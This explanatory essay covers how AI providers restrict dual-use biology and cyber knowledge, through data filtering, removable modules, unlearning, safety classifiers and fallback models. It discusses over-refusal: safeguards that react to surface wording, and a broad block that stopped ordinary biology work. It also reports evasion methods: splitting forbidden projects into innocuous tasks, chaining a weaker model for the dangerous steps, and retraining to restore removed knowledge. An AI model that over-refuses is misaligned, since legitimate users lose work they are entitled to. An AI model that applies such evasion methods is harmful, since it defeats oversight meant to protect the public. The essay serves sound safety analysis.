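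A list of restricted topics works best when dangerous requests look different from useful ones, which is often not the case in biology. A live-vaccine plant and a weapon maker could use the same words to ask how to keep a dangerous pathogen alive. Work on the blood-pressure drug captopril started from the harmful effect of snake venom, and a rule against helping to isolate toxins would have blocked it.

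A test on Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, shows the same overlap in a newer field. Gene therapies often use a harmless type of virus, the adeno-associated virus, to carry genes into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic modifications would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, but its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it falls short of designing a whole virus. But a researcher improving a gene therapy and someone designing a dangerous virus would both want this prediction, and their requests may look the same.

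Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of this kind. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more transmissible. Such research can help people prepare for an outbreak. Anthropic became more suspicious because the application presented the researchers as civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

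Asking users about their purpose would not necessarily help either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Researchers who believed this could have answered a provider's questions honestly and still misled it.

Companies that make synthetic DNA had to decide what to restrict long before chatbot developers did. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who advised on the 2010 US screening guidance as an FBI agent, recalls asking what people were ordering and with what intent. Experts could answer the first question with lists of worrying sequences, but they did much less about the second, which required understanding human behaviour. Model providers face a similar problem, made harder because a sentence is easier to reword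 than a gene. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that models' refusal rates on routine and hazardous research tasks correlated at 0.91, which suggests that safeguards often react to surface wording.

The scope can therefore identify which requests need scrutiny, but the provider needs other evidence to decide who gets an answer to the dual-use ones. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that safeguarding such content will require "account and institutional signals". That leads to vetted access for researchers, which involves paperwork.

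### Where cybersecurity differs

In cybersecurity, a provider can partly separate defensive tasks from offensive ones. A defender can often stop after finding a software flaw and repairing it, while an attacker must also write code that exploits the flaw, move through the victim's network and take the data. A provider can therefore allow much code review and repair while restricting the later stages. Biology has fewer such stopping points because vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen. In cybersecurity, a provider can also ask users to prove that they own the system under test, a check with no close equivalent for research on a virus.

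The separation is incomplete because attackers also need to find flaws, and defenders sometimes have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real. Anthropic describes a criminal who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the criminal had also broken into and extorted. A model that helped find those flaws would have aided both security research and extortion.

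Attackers can also divide forbidden work into permitted pieces. In one case involving malware aimed at people in Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the project into small, ordinary-looking web development tasks. Cybersecurity restrictions therefore have to cover combinations of tasks as well as single ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic included exploitation and a broader range of offensive work because the model was also good at other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving between computers on a network. The broader scope protects against more of the attack, but it also covers more of what professional security testers do.

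### If other models answer anyway

Even if a provider chooses carefully what to restrict, a competitor may answer the same questions. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. Adding a second permissive model brought the total to 384, and six models together reached 388. The other 46 models added nothing, so someone looking for answers gains little by combining models. Four leading closed models, tested together in July, answered only about 60% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none of those answers. However, people can use more permissive models instead of these four.

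People already take advantage of this. One reseller platform that Anthropic investigated sent other companies' more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and concludes that the strictest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. On this view, strict safeguards mostly inconvenience a provider's legitimate users.

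The main weakness of this objection is that it assumes any answer is helpful. BioTIER did not check whether DeepSeek-V3.1's 379 answers were accurate, and a less capable model may fail at the step where a malicious user is stuck. In another of Anthropic's cases, classifiers on the stronger models limited a researcher studying a dangerous influenza virus to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, far less than its more capable models would have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but its estimate is consistent with weaker models' answers being less useful, which BioTIER did not measure. A competitor's permissiveness matters most for tasks that its model can do about as well as the restricted model.

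A second permissive model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same: malicious users know about the first model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. In a long project, for example, a user could benefit from having both models, because one might be better at planning and the other at interpreting results. BioTIER's figures don't rule this out. Extra models added few answers there, but the figures concern only single questions.

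Competition can also give companies an incentive to relax their safeguards. At least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models in some form by October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI remained more protective than the rival and overall risk did not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause but did not promise to remain more protective than the rival. If companies relax their safeguards because a rival's are weaker, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

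A common standard would answer much of the objection, because users gain nothing by switching models if every model refuses. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposed in June 2026 that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with their false positives. These reports would show which providers are permissive and which refuse too much. A common standard would do less about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

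Until such a standard exists, one provider's strict restrictions mainly delay misuse on the tasks where its model is ahead. SecureBio's estimate suggests the delay may last only months. Once a freely available model does a task equally well, the restriction protects the public much less but still hinders the provider's legitimate users just as much, so the provider has to repeat the scoping steps.

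## Removing dangerous knowledge during training

Once a provider has decided what knowledge to restrict, it can keep that knowledge out of a model, or remove it, before anyone uses the model. It can leave dangerous texts out of the training data, as Marshall and colleagues propose for BioTIER's catastrophe tier. It can also confine the knowledge from those texts to one part of the network and later delete that part, or try to erase the knowledge from a finished model. These methods are less precise than a classifier, but their effect can persist after someone downloads the model.

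### How a training-data filter works

Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so providers have to sort them automatically. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage filter for biology. They had a language model pick out 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", from papers related to biological threats. A simple program searches every document for these terms and keeps those that contain fewer than two, which is nearly 92% of them. A small classifier then scores how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the program deletes those above a chosen score.

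The share of documents removed depends on how the developer combines the stages. Keywords alone removed 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the shorter final phase, which uses more scientific text. Adding the classifier after the keywords lowered the final-phase share to 5.0%. With a much more lenient cut-off score, the two stages removed 0.9% of documents in the main phase and 2.0% in the final one.

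The filter deletes many harmless documents. In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Even with the classifier, the filter deleted a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. Losing many texts like the antibiotics entry would matter more than losing articles about basketball, since doctors ask about combining antibiotics.

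*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate method on artificial test documents was to give a large model a written description of the forbidden content. Running this on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so the Anthropic researchers tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and they used the smaller classifier alone. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, rather than by the filter's accuracy on sample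 documents.

Public accounts of commercial filters are much less detailed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from the training text and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

### What filtered models lose

Both teams measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test from 2024. It covers knowledge close to weapons work but contains no weapon recipes. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

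The test is easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned.

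| Test | No filter | Keywords only | Keywords, plus classifier in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. General ability hardly changed, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The higher average in the last column may come from the scientific texts that replaced the deleted ones. However, filtering can damage a small neighbouring field without much effect on a general average. These models were also weak, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the full biology test.

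Anthropic's filtering lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. This is less impressive than the headline figure of a 33% reduction, which is relative to the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Chen and colleagues give the model's size only as "medium". At the filter setting they chose, they found no significant drop in MMLU, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology, although stricter settings lowered the chemistry and biology scores. The unfiltered model knew too little for the experiment to show how filtering would affect a current model. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from 2026, scores 83% on the biology questions.

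### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further (fine-tune it) on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models this way for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of threat-related biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Chen and colleagues left resistance to retraining for future work.

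Other experiments make filtering look more fragile. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This is compatible with the earlier result, because learning to predict the text of papers is easier than learning to answer exam questions about them. But the earlier figure of 300 million tokens comes from one test and doesn't guarantee the same resistance on others.

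The evidence on filtering is less favorable for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) concludes that retraining can reverse the effects of filtering at relatively low cost, and that developers also need to control access to the data or the models. Providers of biological design tools should therefore not rely on filtering results from chatbots.

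### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents causes much of the harm to neighbouring subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead used a classifier to mark individual tokens. The training program then either ignores the marked tokens when it adjusts the model or replaces them with a blank marker. A report on greenhouse farming could keep its account of irrigation and lose only a line about food poisoning.

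They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Blanking out tokens slightly lowered biology scores but had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

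Coarse filtering can also cause over-refusal later. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training data had tokens blanked out learned to do so with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical texts. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to the level of the unfiltered one. This was 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only a few hundred papers. The model's performance on biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone, but less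 than with token filtering.

Critics also object that developers could easily use these tools for other purposes. *Position* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove historical events or political viewpoints from a model. Users would have trouble noticing, since the model would lack the information rather than refuse to give it. This is a reason for providers to disclose what they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

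### Confining knowledge to removable parts

During normal training, any text can change any parameter, so knowledge of virology spreads through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which texts change which parameters. The name comes from the gradient, the calculation that tells the training program how to adjust each parameter. A later version by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, works as follows:

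1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled dangerous, the program adjusts only the reserved part.
3. When it trains on text labelled safe, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

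This method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the dangerous subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The finished model performed about as well in Spanish as one trained normally on less than a million Spanish tokens.

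They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model lost more biology than one trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet it kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. It kept less knowledge of those three subjects than a model whose training data had been filtered to remove only biology articles. General ability fell by as much as if the developers had used 5–6% less computing power. Relearning biology took 350 steps of retraining, about as many as the filtered models needed (325–350).

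Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A provider could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. For models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results were close to those of filtering, and the gap between retained and removed knowledge grew with model size. However, their retraining attacks used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed knowledge.

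These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They added eight experts to each layer, trained them on the dangerous subject while the original experts trained on general text, and then removed the new experts. A light round of unlearning removed some of the remaining dangerous knowledge.

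On Qwen3.5, the score for hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. MMLU fell by 5.2 points compared with the original Qwen3.5, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points because they compare the model before and after cutting out the added experts. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease across the three models tested. Scores in those subjects fell by roughly 20 points, which a medical user would notice. The method was more precise for cybersecurity, lowering MMLU by only 1–2 points.

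### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model without an expensive new training run. The standard method is still RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP in 2024. It changes the model's internal state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. When the model reads dangerous text, RMU pushes this state towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers receive something close to noise. When the model reads harmless text, RMU keeps the state near its original value. Training minimises the average of this sum:

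‖h(dangerous) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖²

Here h is the internal state at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same state before unlearning, and u is the random direction. The number c sets how far to push h along u, and α sets how much weight preserving harmless knowledge gets.

The two halves of the formula conflict when dangerous and harmless texts produce similar internal states, as they often do in biology. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) calls the resulting damage "concept bleeding". In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, RMU damaged biology performance more than any other method at about 1 billion parameters. The damage varies between models. Jin and colleagues found that RMU cut Qwen3.5's hazardous biology score to 44.1% without lowering its MMLU score, but on Google's Gemma 4 it hurt biology and health scores about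 as much as their own method did. A cruder technique, which trains the model to get dangerous text wrong, left all three of their models near chance on general tests when they applied it to biology.

Ronchetti tried to limit the damage by recording which directions in the model's internal state matter for a set of harmless questions, and blocking changes along those directions. On a small Qwen model, this cut compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% and kept 100% accuracy on matched harmless questions. On a small Gemma model, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. The method protects only knowledge resembling those harmless questions, so the model might still be unable to help a vaccine researcher with an unusual problem.

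Unlearned knowledge also comes back easily. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, while the removable-part method withstood seven times as many. Knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen3.5 on ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, its hazardous biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also fail when a model is compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to make it fit on cheaper hardware.

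The model with removable experts rose only from 32.4% to 42.8% after the same fine-tuning. But the researchers fine-tuned it with the added experts still attached and removed them afterwards, so the experts could absorb any returning knowledge. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can safely continue training before release, but it provides little evidence about deliberate retraining after release.

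| | Filtering | Removable parts | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whole documents go, many of them harmless; token filtering is finer | Tolerates labelling mistakes, but nearby biology still suffers | Varies by model; often damages nearby biology |
| Cost | Under 1% extra computing for O'Brien and colleagues; changing the scope means training again | Equivalent to 5–6% of training compute for Shilov and colleagues | Low; no new training from scratch |
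| Permanence | Good in some text models, poor in protein models | Similar to filtering when built in from the start | Poor |
| Open-weight models | Suitable as one layer of protection | Suitable if the provider deletes the part before release | Unsuitable as the only protection |

### Why open-weight models depend on these methods

If a provider removes too narrow a range of dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model before release, it can't correct the copies that people have already downloaded. The protection also has to remain effective after people retrain the model, even for purposes unrelated to weapons.

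The need for computing power won't stop a determined attacker, since the 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think good training material may be harder to get, because WMDP's datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. It is unknown how much of this material an attacker would need. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

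### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it when someone pastes it into the conversation. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract. Their models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

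This matters more for models that can search the web. The model may add little uplift when the answer is a single fact, because the user could find and read the paper without it. It could add more when the user needs help combining many papers or applying them to a failed experiment. In those cases, filtering would protect the public only to the extent that the model lacked the background knowledge to interpret what it found.

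O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. They point to experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. If they are right, filtering should work much better against weapons knowledge than against harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code also requires signatories to assess.

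### Giving the knowledge back to vetted users

To give vetted scientists the virology that a filtered model lacks, the provider could train a second, unfiltered model, at great expense, or teach the filtered one virology later. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that late teaching may work less well. For models on the provider's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, letting trusted users' sessions draw on a database of restricted documents. A filtered model can still use facts pasted into its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering, but here it would let the provider control who gets access to the restricted material. However, looking up a paper is probably a poor substitute for broad knowledge of the field.

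Removable parts handle this better because a provider can keep the complete model on its servers for vetted users and publish the reduced one. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, the complete version scored 2–6 points below the original model on hazardous knowledge after the same fine-tuning, so a vaccine laboratory would lose little. But if the laboratory needs to run the model on its own computers, the provider has to hand over the complete file, and anyone who steals that file also gets the virology knowledge.

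## Blocking dangerous requests while a model is in use

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can leave virology knowledge in the model and decide how to respond to each request. Providers have four ways to do this, which they usually combine: training the model to refuse, training it to give a safe partial answer, running safety classifiers on requests and answers, and passing blocked requests to a weaker model. All four work poorly for open-weight models, partly because users can train the model to stop refusing.

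### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training comes after the main training phase. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals and trains the model to imitate these responses. In a further round, the model writes several answers to each request, a grader (a person or another model) scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also needs to include harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with full answers, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request that mentions a topic such as poison.

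Refusal training needs no second system at run time, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But the model learns to refuse from training examples, so it may not refuse a request that looks unlike them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of the model with its classifiers off. Testers sent it single requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas, including illegal drugs and targeted violence. Without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. With the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation in its chatbot, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests, which eliminated about nine-tenths of the failures, but it wrongly refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

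Dangerous requests are harder to block in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set, or helped before it had established what the user wanted. It also seemed somewhat more willing than its predecessor to accept an academic or historical pretext.

### Safe partial answers

A model trained only to refuse or comply has to judge the request, which is a poor guide when a student and a poisoner use the same words. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead. During training, a grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

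reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas, and in what quantities. The scores here are invented, but full instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal is completely safe but barely helpful, so it might get a reward of 0.1. An answer that names the products never to mix and explains what to do after an accident, but leaves out the quantities, might get 0.7. Over many such examples, the model learns to give as much help as it safely can. A refusal that points the user to a safe alternative also gets credit for helpfulness.

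OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. The researchers found that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests and more helpful than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. The reduced severity matters most for biology, where an unsafe answer does much less damage if it is vague than if it is complete.

Partial answers can give away too much, though. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, and Anthropic attributes most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. A drug charity might well prefer that answer, and Anthropic says it grades this test strictly. The same habit would be more harmful if a user were asking about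 a failed virus culture.

### From written rules to a working classifier

A user who persuades the model to answer a dangerous request defeats both of these methods at once. A safety classifier is a separate system, so the user has to get past it too.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described how to build classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. They began with a "constitution", a written list of what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model then wrote large numbers of requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers varied the language and style of these examples to imitate attempts at evasion. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. The second checks an answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway. Each classifier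 produces a score and blocks anything that scores above a threshold the provider chooses.

Anthropic built its newer cyber classifiers by starting from real examples of forbidden exchanges and repeatedly adding attacks invented by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

The written rules largely determine how wide a range of requests a classifier blocks. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules include a category called high-risk dual use, which covers activities such as developing exploits or moving between computers inside a network. Professional security testers do this work every day under contract, but a classifier with access only to the conversation can't check who they are or who authorised the work. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for general users until it has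 better ways to restrict access to people it trusts.

In the 2025 tests, classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary traffic refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

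Most of the saving comes from checking conversations in two stages. A *probe*, a very small classifier, takes as input the numbers that the main model already computes while processing a conversation. The probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have the same design. A probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model uses the probe's output to help determine whether to block it.

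The 0.05% figure applies to classifiers that target a narrow set of weapons topics. A provider that uses the same technology to block all of biology will block far more requests, however accurate the classifier is, because the broader topic covers more of them.

### The arithmetic of rare requests

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

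If the provider cuts false positives by 85% and catches just as many harmful requests, it still blocks about 1,500 harmless requests, and one in 16 blocked requests is harmful. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would stop only one more harmful request. For most users, then, nearly all the possible improvement would come from reducing false positives.

The one miss matters because a determined person will try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a good reason for providers to watch for accounts that repeatedly trip a classifier, instead of judging each request in isolation.

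A classifier's overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in one field. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests concern biology and half of the 10,000 wrong flags fall on them. The overall rate is still 1%, but the classifier wrongly blocks a quarter of the biology requests.

### What a safety margin buys

A provider can't choose the number of misses and the number of false positives separately. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces the first and raises the second. With invented but plausible figures for the same million requests, the choice might look like this:

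| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 99 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Strict, with a wide safety margin | 100 | 0 | 50,000 |

Tightening the threshold from lenient to middle blocks 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped, while tightening it from middle to strict blocks another 40,000 to stop the last harmful one.

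Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad a miss is. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if the model answers a harmful request, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of *pH* and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the provider should block when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If missing a harmful request is 100,000 times worse than blocking a legitimate one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. For biological weapons, the ratio could be far larger, and the formula would justify blocking almost everything. This is as much a weakness of the reasoning as an argument for wide margins. Providers can only guess at *H*, the harm from a missed request, and they have little idea of *C*, the harm from a wrong block, unless they measure what legitimate users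 lose.

A margin also protects against attempts to get round the classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that most such attempts unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the margin is wide, a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic considers a method that Amazon researchers found in June to be an example. The method led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one, but every weaker model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

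The finding still led to a US government order and a suspension of the model that month. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Since the method had exposed no capabilities that weaker models lacked, the change inconvenienced programmers for a fairly small gain in safety, although the government may have needed to see some improvement after just restricting the model.

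Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a provider has to build a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which requires clearer rules and better training data.

### Falling back to a weaker model

According to Anthropic, when a classifier blocks a request in Claude's apps, the system re-runs the request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses when a request is blocked. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves, so a hospital app without one may get no answer to a blocked request.

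The classifiers scan all of the model's input, including files, search results and saved memories. A doctor who asks for a summary of a PDF can therefore trigger a fallback because of a paragraph she hasn't read.

A fallback reduces *C* in the formula, so the provider can use a wider margin. But it also makes blocking less effective, because malicious users get the weaker model's answer too. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks compared with Opus 4.8, because its classifiers fired on all the cyber capability tests and passed the work to that model. The strength of this argument depends on the safeguards on Opus 4.8. The fallback model can also change. Fable's biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 by August, which gave malicious as well as legitimate users a more capable model.

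People can also deliberately combine a restricted model with a weaker one. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1 and never got one from that model alone. In four sessions, the testers got an exploit by splitting the work into requests that looked defensive or educational and having a less capable model supply the dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that the weaker model could have done about as well unaided, which would mean Fable contributed little, but this is a prediction rather than a test result.

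### Claude Fable from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad safeguards. Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, handled requests on cybersecurity, most requests on biology and chemistry, and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, but biologists could expect a fallback in most of their working sessions.

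Anthropic started with a broad block so that it could release the model sooner. It no longer trusted its older, narrow block, and a more precise classifier wasn't ready. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, while a broad block let people in other fields use it immediately.

Users complained almost immediately. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Over the following weeks the over-blocking became a running joke (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). One observer said that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Others complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions in the middle of a task.

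Some critics rejected the reasoning itself. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science and is a net loss for humanity. He was responding to Fable's limits on AI research, but the objection applies to biology too.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, just as they could have if Fable 5 had not been released, so the broad block left them no worse off than a delay would have. Neyshabur's objection gets stronger the longer the block lasts. An eight-week block is an inconvenience, but if the block remains while each new model widens the gap between verified and ordinary users, it begins to determine who can do leading research.

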